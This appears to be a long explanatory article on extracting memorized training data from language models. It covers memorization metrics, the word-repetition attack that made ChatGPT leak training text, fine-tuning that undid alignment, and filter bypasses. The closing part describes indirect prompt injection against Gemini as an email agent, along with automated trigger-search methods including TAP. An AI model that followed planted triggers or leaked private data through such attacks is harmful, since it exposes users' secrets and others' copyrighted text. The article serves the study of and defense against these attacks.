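The researchers began with nine models from the GPT-Neo, Pythia and RedPajama families, whose developers had published both the models and the training data. To run the 2021 attack, they downloaded 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and used random five-token runs from it as prompts. They generated a billion tokens with each model and consulted the training data only afterward, to see which parts of the output were copies.

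Searching terabytes of text for every output would take too long, so the researchers built a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For "banana", the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Any string that occurs in the text is the start of some suffix, so a program can find "nan" by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. With a trillion entries, this takes about 40 steps.

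An output counted as memorized if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data. To choose that length, the researchers compared the data with news articles written after the datasets were complete. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded monotonous text, such as repeated spaces or lists of numbers.

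A later experiment supports the choice. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the openly documented model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries that appeared after its training data ended. When they checked only the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had seen and about 1.84% of those it had not. About a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore be text the model can predict without having seen it. When they checked 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one passage behind the second figure turned out not to be new to the model. The 13-word rule in the 2022 Gopher experiment is much closer to 10 tokens than to 50, so more of its matches may be coincidences.

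### A stand-in for secret training data

The other nine models included Meta's LLaMA and OPT, whose full training data Nasr and colleagues did not have. They therefore combined four large public collections of training text (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a corpus of 9 terabytes. Its suffix array took up 45 terabytes, so they split it into 32 pieces that would each fit into memory. Building the array and running every search in the study took one large machine three weeks.

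A model is very unlikely to produce an exact sequence of 50 varied tokens from an existing web page by chance, although a match in this corpus does not prove that the developer trained on that particular copy. The larger error is that the method misses any memorized text the corpus doesn't contain, so the resulting rates are lower bounds.

Two checks on ChatGPT output give an idea of how much the corpus misses. In a random 200-gigabyte subset, the researchers found just under 20% of the matches they found in the full corpus. From the way matches increased with corpus size, they estimated that doubling the corpus might add another 20%, assuming the new text resembled the old. They also searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web, compared with 70 in the corpus. They accepted nearly exact matches in the hand search, which may explain part of the difference.

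### Which models copied most

The table gives results for some of the models. The third column is the share of output tokens that belong to a copied sequence of at least 50 tokens.

| Model | Training data | Memorized share of output | Different 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | Public | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama 7B | Public | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Public | 0.453% | 811,384 |
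| GPT-Neo 6B | Public | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| LLaMA 7B | Not public | 0.294% | 627,719 |
| LLaMA 65B | Not public | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| OPT 1.3B | Not public | 0.031% | 38,941 |
| OPT 6.7B | Not public | 0.094% | 108,787 |

The share alone can mislead, since a model that produced the same software license thousands of times would score high while revealing very little. The last column corrects for this by counting each sequence once. But the sequences overlap, so the counts are much higher than the number of separate passages. A copied passage of 100 tokens, for example, contains 51 sequences.

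Within a family, larger models generally copied more. LLaMA 65B produced almost five times as many different memorized sequences as LLaMA 7B. GPT-Neo was a partial exception. The 6B model produced more different memorized sequences than the 2.7B model, but its memorized share was slightly lower (0.220% against 0.236%).

Long training seems to have a similar effect. Meta trained OPT on less text than a common guideline recommends for models of its size, and LLaMA on more. Training on more text improves a small model without making it more expensive to run. LLaMA 7B's memorized share was three times that of OPT 6.7B, but the two families also differ in their data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of longer training. More direct evidence comes from a test on other models, in which the attack recovered more of the training data when the developers had made more passes over it.

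Pythia comes in versions trained with and without duplicate documents, and the versions trained without them had slightly higher memorized shares. Nasr and colleagues think the duplicate removal was too coarse to prevent memorization, but they could not explain why the share went up.

Some differences between families are hard to interpret. Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B are about equally accurate, yet Mistral's memorized share was 0.515% and Falcon's was 0.069%. (The paper's text reverses this comparison.) The gap could arise because the corpus resembles Mistral's training data more closely, but this is less plausible because the corpus includes part of Falcon's training data.

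### Estimating what the attack had not yet found

The number of distinct memorized sequences kept growing even after several hundred billion tokens of output, and the models' ranking could change as output increased. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct memorized sequences than GPT-Neo 6B. With much more output, Pythia began to repeat the same sequences, and GPT-Neo overtook it.

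To estimate the total number of memorized passages, Nasr and colleagues first considered mark-and-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist marks and releases N fish, later catches K fish, and finds that L of them are marked. The estimated population is NK/L. This works if every fish is equally easy to catch. Suppose a lake holds 100 bold fish, half of which are caught each time, and 900 shy fish, a tenth of which are caught each time. Each catch then contains 140 fish, and about 34 are caught both times. The estimate is 140 × 140 / 34, or about 576, when the lake holds 1,000. The method also badly underestimates the number of memorized passages, because a model produces some of them far more often than others.

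The Good-Turing estimate does not require all passages to be equally likely. In its simplest form, it estimates the probability that the next item will be new by dividing the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a model has produced memorized text 100 times, and 20 of the 40 different passages have appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next memorized output is a new passage is 20/100, or 20%. When many passages have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet.

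The researchers forecast how many different passages a longer attack would find by simulating one draw after another. For example, if 20 of the first 100 draws gave passages seen only once, a new passage on the next draw would make the count 21 out of 101, while a repeat of one of those 20 would make it 19 out of 101. They also smoothed the probabilities, because counts of rare events are noisy.

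The forecasts were still far too low when they started from little data. Using a billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B's output, the method predicted about 3.6 million different memorized sequences, but the researchers found more than 30 million when they generated roughly 500 times as much text. The forecast of 16.7 million for LLaMA 65B, also based on a billion tokens, is therefore better read as a minimum.

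### Do the two definitions pick out the same text?

Earlier researchers had published a list of 16,647 passages from The Pile, labeled by whether GPT-Neo 6B could complete them. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens in their attack and checked which of these passages appeared in the output.

| | Completed from the true beginning | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted with random prompts | 1,799 | 618 |
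| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The model could complete 5,010 of the passages, or 30.1%, and the attack extracted 2,417, or 14.5%. Since models typically complete about 1% of their training data, these percentages apply only to the list, not to The Pile as a whole. The overlap is more informative because it shows that an attacker with random snippets of Wikipedia recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 passages the model could complete, about 36%. A better attack or a larger budget might recover some of the other 3,211.

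This makes the completion test a reasonable guide to what an attacker could get, and Nasr and colleagues recommend it to developers because it is much easier to run than an attack. But the attack also extracted 618 passages that the model had failed to complete, so the test doesn't give the upper limit that researchers had assumed it did. Nasr and colleagues suspected the cause was greedy decoding, in which software always picks the most probable next token.

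### Counting more than one try

A year later, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed how greedy decoding can miss memorized text. In one example, the model's first choice matched the training passage for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was its second choice, so greedy decoding took a different token and never returned to the passage. If it had taken the second choice, every remaining token would have been correct. With ordinary random sampling, the model reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

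If a single try succeeds with probability q, a user who tries n times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if that probability is at least p. The passage in the example takes about six tries on average to extract, and 14 tries for a 90% chance of success. The researchers can calculate q without running all these tries by having the model process the true passage once and multiplying the probabilities of each correct token.

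Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, part of The Pile, with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With unlimited tries, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. To check that these were not lucky guesses, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails from a different collection that the model had not seen. With 500,000 tries and p set at 0.9, they could extract 4.4% of the training emails but only 0.3% of the unseen ones.

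Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the risk. The extraction rate was close to zero for a user who gets only a few tries and needs near-certain success. Greedy decoding can even rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B appeared more vulnerable to extraction than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of tries.

With unlimited tries, a model could eventually produce almost any passage, even one it had not memorized. To address this, Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older text from the later book, then found the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token sequence in what remained. They counted a sequence from the older book as memorized only if the model gave it a higher probability than that.

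By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of another book, *Killer Instinct*. But the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the sequence at least once, which is nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it passes such a comparison and a fixed procedure would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies. This definition drops the condition that the attacker has no access to the training data, and the book tests used the true preceding text as prompts, so the 12.3% is closer to what Nasr and colleagues call discoverable memorization.

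### Rates for Gemma and Gemini

Google uses the completion test on its own Gemini models and on Gemma, its family of models that anyone can download. The testers give the model 50 tokens of a training passage and compare the next 50 tokens it generates with the original. They record an exact match if the two are identical, or an approximate match if they differ by at most 10%, or about five tokens. Approximate matches matter because, as *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) points out, a model can reproduce memorized text with small changes that make it look new.

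Reported memorization rates have fallen with successive models. *Gemma* (2024) found a rate comparable to that of PaLM, an earlier Google model, and about 50% more memorized text when approximate matches were included. *Gemma 2* (2024) put the rate below 0.1%. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a much lower rate than for any earlier model. It found approximate memorization about 24 times as common as exact memorization, so an exact-match test would have missed most of the memorized text. For *Gemini 2.5*, Google tested more than 700,000 documents and again found much less memorization than in its earlier models.

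Google also searched the memorized outputs for personal information, using a tool that tends to raise false alarms. The tool flagged some in the first Gemma's outputs but none in those of Gemma 3 or the Gemini 2 models. It searched only memorized outputs, so it had less text to search as memorization fell.

The Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 reports show memorization rates only as bars on a logarithmic chart, so outsiders can see the direction of the trend but can't calculate much from it. Hayes and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, list an earlier Gemini report among those that rely on a single try with greedy decoding, and *Gemini 2.5* follows that report's method. Rates for 100 or 1,000 tries would show how much an ordinary user could extract, and would take no more computation.

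Google has also tried to prevent memorization during training. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy. The training software limits how much any single sequence of 1,024 tokens can influence an update, then adds random noise. This mathematically guarantees that including a given sequence can raise the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, plus about one in ten billion. The guarantee treats each copy of a sequence separately, so it is weaker for repeated text, and some documents could occur up to seven times.

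The researchers tested the model on about a million training samples and detected no exact or approximate memorization, although they had used the older training recipe of Gemma 2. Avoiding memorization reduced the model's ability. It performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for the Gemma 3 model of the same size.

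## Extracting training data from ChatGPT

When Nasr and colleagues tried their attack on ChatGPT, it seemed to fail. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model that OpenAI sold to developers, by asking it to write out random snippets of Wikipedia and continue them. Of the 50 million tokens they collected, only 0.02% belonged to passages copied from their corpus. The lowest rate in the earlier tests, from OPT 1.3B, was 0.031%. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that follows instructions but isn't built for conversation, was 0.85%, about 40 times the chat model's.

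Despite the low figure, it seemed more likely that the chat model had memorized a lot of text, and that something kept it from outputting that text, than that it had memorized very little. Larger models tend to memorize more, and gpt-3.5-turbo performed too well to be a very small model.

The chat format may have made memorized text harder to extract. Chat software marks who is speaking in each message, so the model always starts a new reply, and an attacker can't make it just continue a sentence. Alignment training may also have contributed. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage about the BBC that it had memorized, it replied that they hadn't provided complete information.

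### How repetition ended the chat behavior

In the successful attack, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times, then started writing unrelated text, a change the researchers call divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part matched web pages word for word. The researchers think the model had dropped its chat behavior and gone back to continuing internet text, as it had learned to do in pre-training.

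The amount of training text extracted depended on the word used, with the most productive word yielding 164 times as much as the least productive. Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less copied text even when it did diverge. In these tests, the attack worked only with words that the model processes as a single token.

Several people noticed the strange behavior without realizing that it leaked training data. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, describe how the security team at Dropbox, a file storage company, noticed in April 2023 that repeated characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions and write irrelevant text. The team thought the models had made this text up. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post published with the paper, Milad Nasr came across the effect on July 11 while working on a different attack. He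 and his colleagues recognized the leak only on July 31, when they compared the output with The Pile and found long matches. Other researchers described the same behavior online in early August, also without realizing that some of the text was training data. Readers can't easily tell copied text from invented text, so the corpus was as important to the discovery as the attack.

### What the attack recovered

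Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in fees to OpenAI. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version, reports 27,171 passages for the same $200, or less than one cent each. Roughly 3% of the model's output was copied text, about 150 times the rate with the Wikipedia snippets and about three times the rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

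The longest passage, a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000 characters, and several hundred others had more than 1,000. The model also produced:

- paragraphs from novels and complete poems
- the abstract of a paper in *Nature*
- fragments of computer code
- a bitcoin address
- web addresses containing long random strings

Random strings are especially good evidence of memorization, because a model has practically no chance of guessing one.

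The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers, email and physical addresses, social media handles, and names with birthdays. They counted an item as real if they found it in the corpus. By this standard, 16.9% of the outputs contained memorized personal information. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real items. In the 2022 Gopher experiment, by contrast, only about 17% of the distinct phone numbers were in the training data.

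The 16.9% corresponds to about 2,500 outputs, but that doesn't mean thousands of people had their details exposed. The paper refers to dozens of individuals, so many of the items may have been repeats or the contact details of organizations. In the 2025 version, which counts only phone numbers and email addresses, 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5%) contained them.

A real attacker would also need to know which outputs were genuine training data. Nasr and colleagues tried a test from earlier research that compares how predictable a text is to a language model with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Text that the model predicts easily but the program compresses poorly may be memorized. About 30% of the outputs the test selected were on the web, the same share as in the whole sample they had checked by hand. The test therefore seems to have added little, and these numbers don't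 support their description of it as highly precise.

An attacker could search the web instead, as the researchers did, but this can only confirm output that matches public text, so the experiment can't show how much private text the model would reveal. The model could, however, reproduce passages with random strings and contact details, and nothing about the attack suggests that it wouldn't also work on private text if a developer had trained on any.

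### From several megabytes to a gigabyte

The researchers extracted several megabytes of ChatGPT's training data. The often-repeated claim that an attacker could extract a gigabyte is an extrapolation. More than 93% of the memorized passages appeared only once, so there were clearly many more to find, but this doesn't establish how many.

The Good-Turing method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. The researchers advise against relying on that number, because they had extracted far too little text from ChatGPT for an accurate estimate.

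The researchers based the larger estimate on comparing growth curves. ChatGPT produced new memorized sequences faster than any of the open models, and the rate had hardly begun to fall. If its curve continued roughly like GPT-Neo 6B's, the total would reach hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. The researchers expect the true amount to be higher. But the estimate assumes that two very different models would run out of new sequences at a similar rate, and nobody tested that assumption.

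If $200 buys five megabytes of training data, extracting a gigabyte would cost $40,000, even if the model never repeated itself. A company or a government could afford that, but it would no longer be an attack that anyone with a credit card could run.

### Alignment training hid the memorized text

From the extracted passages, the researchers had a list of texts that ChatGPT had certainly memorized, which outsiders almost never have. They used it to check whether the standard completion test would have revealed this memorization. They gave the model each of the 1,000 longest passages without its last 50 tokens and asked for the rest.

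The researchers gave the chat model the beginnings of passages it had written in response to a different prompt. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly and came within about five tokens on another 4%. Given the same beginnings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75% exactly and 84% to within about five tokens.

These percentages show that both models had memorized many of the same texts. They don't measure how much of its training data either model memorized, because the researchers chose passages they already knew the chat model could produce. OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so the shared passages must have come mainly from pre-training, and later training had not erased them. Pre-training usually lasts far longer than fine-tuning, which may be why fine-tuning erased so little.

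*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that a model can't reproduce a long, distinctive passage unless its parameters contain the information needed to do so. Alignment training made ChatGPT much less likely to produce memorized text in ordinary use, so users rarely see it by accident. But the training offers little protection against someone who looks for an unusual prompt.

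Outside auditors usually have access only to the chat model. Even an auditor with a perfect list of memorized passages would have seen ChatGPT fail to reproduce more than nine out of ten of them. The auditor could easily have concluded that memorization was rare, although ChatGPT was the most vulnerable model in the study. The problem would probably have shown up in a test of the base model, which OpenAI had not released. A published memorization rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states whether it tested the base model or the chat model.

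*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* recommends testing the base model, the aligned model and the complete product. It also acknowledges that base-model results can make a chatbot look worse than it is. Any model trained on the internet can write hate speech, for example, and alignment training is meant to stop it, so finding hate speech in the base model would tell an auditor almost nothing about the chatbot. A high rate of memorized text in the base model, however, indicates a problem the developer can fix by removing duplicates from the training data or limiting memorization during training.

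### Undoing alignment with a few dollars of training

The chat model and its sibling differ in chat format as well as training, so the format could account for part of the gap between 3.5% and 75% in the completion test. The 2025 version of the study adds an experiment that uses a single model.

OpenAI lets customers pay to fine-tune its models on their own examples. For $3, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples of continuing a text instead of answering a message. They did the same with GPT-4 for $30, using access that OpenAI gave to a limited number of researchers. They then gave each model 1,000 random snippets of Wikipedia and measured how much of the output was copied, excluding anything copied from the fine-tuning examples.

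| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on documents from The Pile | After fine-tuning on passages extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

A thousand short examples can't teach a model thousands of unrelated passages, so the text must have been in the models before the researchers fine-tuned them. The exact percentages are uncertain because the samples are small. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 2.48% in this experiment and 0.85% in the earlier, much larger one.

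Llama 2 provides the clearest evidence that alignment training hides memorized text, because Meta released both the base model and the chat model. The base model produced copied text at a rate of 4.11%. The chat model produced none until the researchers fine-tuned it, which raised its rate to 1.44%, about a third of the base model's. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the rest of the memorized text is still in the model and that a better attack could extract it. Alignment training may instead have erased some of it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

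Fine-tuning also let the researchers extract particular texts, which the word-repetition attack doesn't allow. Given the opening of a passage that ChatGPT was known to have memorized, fine-tuned versions of gpt-3.5-turbo reproduced the next 50 tokens in more than 75% of cases. For excerpts from published books, the rate was about 4% for gpt-3.5-turbo and about 6% for GPT-4. These two rates are minimums, since some of the books may not have been in OpenAI's training data.

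A fine-tuned GPT-4 could also continue many of the *New York Times* articles named in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, but it was less successful with randomly chosen articles from the same period. A filter seemed to stop gpt-3.5-turbo after a few words when its output matched an article from the lawsuit, but the fine-tuned GPT-4 had no such filter. Nasr and colleagues expect extraction through fine-tuning to be harder to prevent than the repetition attack, because customers pay for fine-tuning to change how the model behaves.

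### The same attack on other models

In 2023, the researchers reported that the repetition attack worked on no other production model they had tried. But in the 2025 version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in the meantime, diverged in 44% of 3,750 runs. Only 0.35% of the text in those runs was copied, and it came from 23 documents, a tiny leak compared with ChatGPT's. The test cost $113, or about $5 per document.

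All 12 open models in the study also diverged, but at very different rates. Pythia 1.4B diverged 85.3% of the time, while OPT 1.3B, a model of similar size, did so 32.3% of the time. The open models almost never went on to produce memorized text, which happened in less than 0.05% of cases for the two Pythia models and less than 0.14% for LLaMA 65B. Pythia had memorized a lot of text, since prompting with Wikipedia snippets had extracted hundreds of thousands of different sequences. Divergence and the recitation of training data are evidently separate vulnerabilities, and ChatGPT was unusual in having both.

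### Why repetition has this effect

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues offered three possible explanations, which they labeled as speculation. One concerns how much ChatGPT had memorized. Good text is limited, so OpenAI may have trained the model for longer by making many passes over the same documents, and repeated passes make extraction easier. OpenAI has not disclosed how many passes it made.

Their other two ideas are about the repetition itself. One is that repeating a single token is unstable. The researchers could measure this only on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI didn't provide probabilities for the chat model. After 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions.

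The last explanation is that a long run of one word might cause the model to start afresh, as if at the beginning of a new document. Developers join many training documents into one long sequence and put a special token between them, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before this token. OpenAI blocks users from entering the token, but repeating a word might have a similar effect. The researchers found some support for this in LLaMA 7B. As a word was repeated, the model's internal values for it became more and more like those for the token that marks the beginning of a text.

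*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind researchers and two outside colleagues, later described a mechanism that fits this last idea. It involves attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a weighted average over that token and all the earlier ones. The weights must add up to 1, even when nothing earlier is relevant. Trained models usually put much of the surplus weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. This seems to help them write fluently.

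To do this, the model has to identify the first token. In Llama 2, the first attention layer gives most of its weight to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others before it, so all its weight falls on itself, which makes its output recognizably different from that of other tokens. A single neuron in a later layer responds to this difference by adding very large values to the token's internal representation, and these values attract attention in subsequent layers.

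This method fails when one word is repeated many times. Suppose a prompt has 10 tokens of instructions followed by a repeated word, and every token gets equal weight. The instructions make up half of the average after 10 repetitions, but only 1% after 990. The average is then almost the same as if the word stood alone at the beginning of a text. Yona and colleagues proved that the difference shrinks toward zero as the repetitions increase, even when the weights are unequal. The model therefore treats the repeated words as first tokens, which disrupts its normal processing.

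To check that the neurons they had identified were responsible, the researchers switched them off. The unusually large values fell sharply for both the first token and the repeated words. The researchers then wrote a small patch that keeps the neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. In their examples, the patched models kept repeating the word as asked. Scores on five standard tests changed by less than two percentage points across three models.

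Yona and colleagues explain how a model can lose track of its instructions, but say they don't know why memorized text follows. Their main example of a leak, from Pythia 12B, is a paraphrase of a web page in the training data, so it wouldn't count under the 50-token rule. Some words didn't create attention sinks however often they were repeated, and the way Llama 2 identifies the first token was specific to that model. The researchers couldn't examine ChatGPT's internals. Their account of why Llama 2 stops behaving normally is convincing, but it is only suggestive about why training data leaks, which is what made the attack important.

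### Disclosure and OpenAI's response

Nasr and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30, 2023, and published it on November 28, after the 90-day disclosure period that is standard in computer security. They also sent drafts to the developers of the open models. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of OpenAI, and the team thanked OpenAI in the paper for working with them on a fix.

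Around the time the paper appeared, OpenAI began blocking prompts that contained a single repeated token. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that requests to repeat a word forever also produced a warning that they might violate OpenAI's rules.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* had warned that this kind of fix would not be enough. It distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is one way of taking advantage of it. A filter for repeated words targets the exploit but leaves the vulnerability in place, which was that the model had memorized a great deal of text and could be pushed out of its chat behavior.

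The warning proved correct within weeks. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found variants that passed the filter and made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge. They reported the variants on January 24, and OpenAI confirmed the problem and extended the filter by January 29. Yona and colleagues later showed that other inputs can create attention sinks without exact repetition, but they didn't measure how often these inputs cause leaks.

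The evidence that GPT-4 leaked training data this way is weaker than the evidence for GPT-3.5. Nasr and colleagues (2025) report that the repetition attack did not work on GPT-4. Breitenbach and Wood got GPT-4 to produce a close but inexact copy of a passage from Genesis, though not on every attempt. Because the Bible appears so often on the internet, this result is weak evidence of whether the model would reveal a text that appeared only once or twice in its training data.

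OpenAI's changes also prevent outsiders from repeating the original experiment. Attacks on deployed products generally have this weakness. Researchers can show that a system in public use had a serious flaw, but the company can change the system at any time, and outsiders cannot check whether the flaw is gone or only harder to exploit.

### Extraction from newer production models

More recent studies have focused on whole books rather than random passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They extracted text from copyrighted books despite safeguards in the models and the surrounding software. The amounts varied, but the researchers used different settings for each model, so the results can't be used to rank the four companies. Newer models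 have since succeeded all four.

The finding still matters for Gemini, even though Google's own completion test had found much less memorization in Gemini 2.5 than in earlier models. A model may memorize a tiny share of its training data and still reproduce long stretches of certain books, especially popular ones that appear many times online. Those books would barely change an average over all documents.

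Newer models also create a risk of the opposite error, seeing extraction where there is none. They are good at following instructions, including instructions to repeat text the user has supplied. Cooper and colleagues point out that a test whose prompt already contains the target text can show a high success rate for this reason alone, and that capable models copy passages that were not in their training data just as well. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT avoids this problem because its prompts contained little more than one word, and the model replied with pages of text written by other people.

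## Simulated prompt injection attacks on Gemini as an agent

In the attack on ChatGPT, the attacker typed the prompt, and the leaked text came from the model's training data. If an assistant reads email, a stranger can attack it by sending the user a message that contains instructions for the assistant. When the user asks for a summary, the model may carry out those instructions. Researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the model through data that it reads for someone else, and they call the planted text a trigger.

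*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated indirect prompt injection attacks on purpose-built test applications and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Kai Greshake and his colleagues coined the term, according to Google's January 2025 blog post *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. Shi and colleagues later measured how well the attacks worked on Gemini. They simulated an assistant with access to private information, used software to write and improve the triggers, and counted how often the information reached the attacker. They first tested Gemini 2.0 without added defenses, as a baseline for the defenses they tested later.

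### What the attacker controls

Suppose a user tells the assistant her passport number while planning a trip, then asks for a summary of her latest email. The assistant fetches the email, which becomes part of the prompt. If the attack in the email succeeds, the model outputs a function call that sends the passport number to an address the attacker chose. Otherwise, it writes the summary.

The attacker controls only the email text in the prompt. They haven't seen the conversation and don't know the passport number or how the user will word the request. The attack succeeds only if the model makes one specific function call that contains the passport number.

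Software can check this condition exactly, whereas the Gopher experiment relied on a classifier. But the strict condition misses some harm. If the assistant sent the attacker eight of the nine digits of a passport number, the attack would count as a failure, even though an attacker who knew which digit was missing would have only ten numbers to try. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the trigger.

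### One trigger for many conversations

Shi and colleagues express the attacker's goal as an expected success rate. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for the trigger t that maximizes

E[ 1{ M(s, u, t) = send(s) } ]

Here s is the secret and the conversation that contains it, and u is the user's request. M(s, u, t) is the model's output given s, u and the trigger t, and send(s) is the function call that sends the secret to the attacker. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the output is that call and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the secrets and requests the attacker might encounter. The attacker wants the single trigger that gets the secret sent to them in the largest share of conversations.

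A trigger that works very well in one conversation can score poorly on this measure. For example, a trigger might succeed 95% of the time when the user has been discussing travel and never otherwise. If 30% of conversations involve travel, its overall success rate is 28.5%, less than half that of a trigger that succeeds 60% of the time in every conversation.

The trigger also can't contain the secret, since the attacker doesn't know it. The model has to find the secret in the conversation and copy it into the function call. *Gemini 2.5* describes this as harder for an attacker than getting a model to misbehave in some general way. But an attacker who has found such a trigger can send it unchanged to thousands of people.

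### Why a yes-or-no result is hard to improve on

Many automated attacks on language models were designed for jailbreaks, in which the user gets a model to break its safety rules. A jailbreak can partly succeed, since a model asked for dangerous instructions might refuse outright, give a vague answer or supply most of the steps. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) used a second language model to score each reply, so the software could build on prompts that had drawn slightly better answers.

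In the Gemini tests, an ordinary summary of the email and a function call with one wrong digit both count as failures. When most triggers fail, the number of successes gives an attacker little information for improving them.

The attacker therefore needs a finer measure of progress. With graybox access, the attacker can use the probability of the desired function call. For black-box access, Shi and colleagues compared texts by edit distance, the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. A call with one wrong digit is one edit away from success, while a call with no passport number is at least nine edits away. The attacker can then keep the trigger that came closer, even though both failed.

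### Four ways to write a trigger

A person who writes triggers by hand submits one to the model, reads the response and revises the trigger. Shi and colleagues automated this loop with four methods, which differ in what they change and how much the attacker can see.

Actor Critic uses a red model to write triggers in ordinary language. The target model returns a probability that the trigger will succeed, and the red model uses that probability to revise the text until it finds a trigger that works across conversations. The attack needs graybox access and tests whether increasingly persuasive wording can overcome the target model's resistance. The loop resembles the reinforcement learning that Perez and colleagues used on Gopher, except that the score measures progress toward one particular action.

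Beam Search starts with a plain request for the secret. If the model doesn't comply, the software adds random tokens to the end of the request and checks whether the probability of success has risen. It keeps the tokens if so, removes them if not, and repeats. The added text needn't mean anything, so this method can find weaknesses that no one would think of exploiting through persuasion. It also needs graybox access. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that filters can easily detect meaningless strings, which makes natural-language attacks more dangerous in practice.

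Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) adapts Mehrotra and colleagues' jailbreak method. In the original, a red model writes several variations of a prompt. An evaluator, another language model, discards those that seem unlikely to work, and the rest go to the target model. The evaluator then scores the replies. If none is a successful jailbreak, the best prompts become the starting points for the next round.

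Mehrotra and colleagues got GPT-4 to comply with 90% of a set of harmful requests this way, using an average of 28.8 queries per request. The best earlier method achieved 60% with 37.7 queries. They also tested which parts of the method mattered. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate fell from 84% to 48% when the red model wrote only one variation per round. Without the pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the original, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

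Shi and colleagues adapted TAP for Gemini by changing the goal from harmful text to the function call and replacing the evaluator's score with edit distance. TAP needs only black-box access. It can generate role-playing scenarios and other stories in which handing over the secret seems appropriate.

Linear Generation is a useful comparison with TAP because it develops triggers in a single sequence rather than a branching tree. The drop from 84% to 48% in the jailbreak experiment suggests how much losing the branches can weaken an attack, although jailbreaks and prompt injections have different goals.

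### Two thousand invented conversations per scenario

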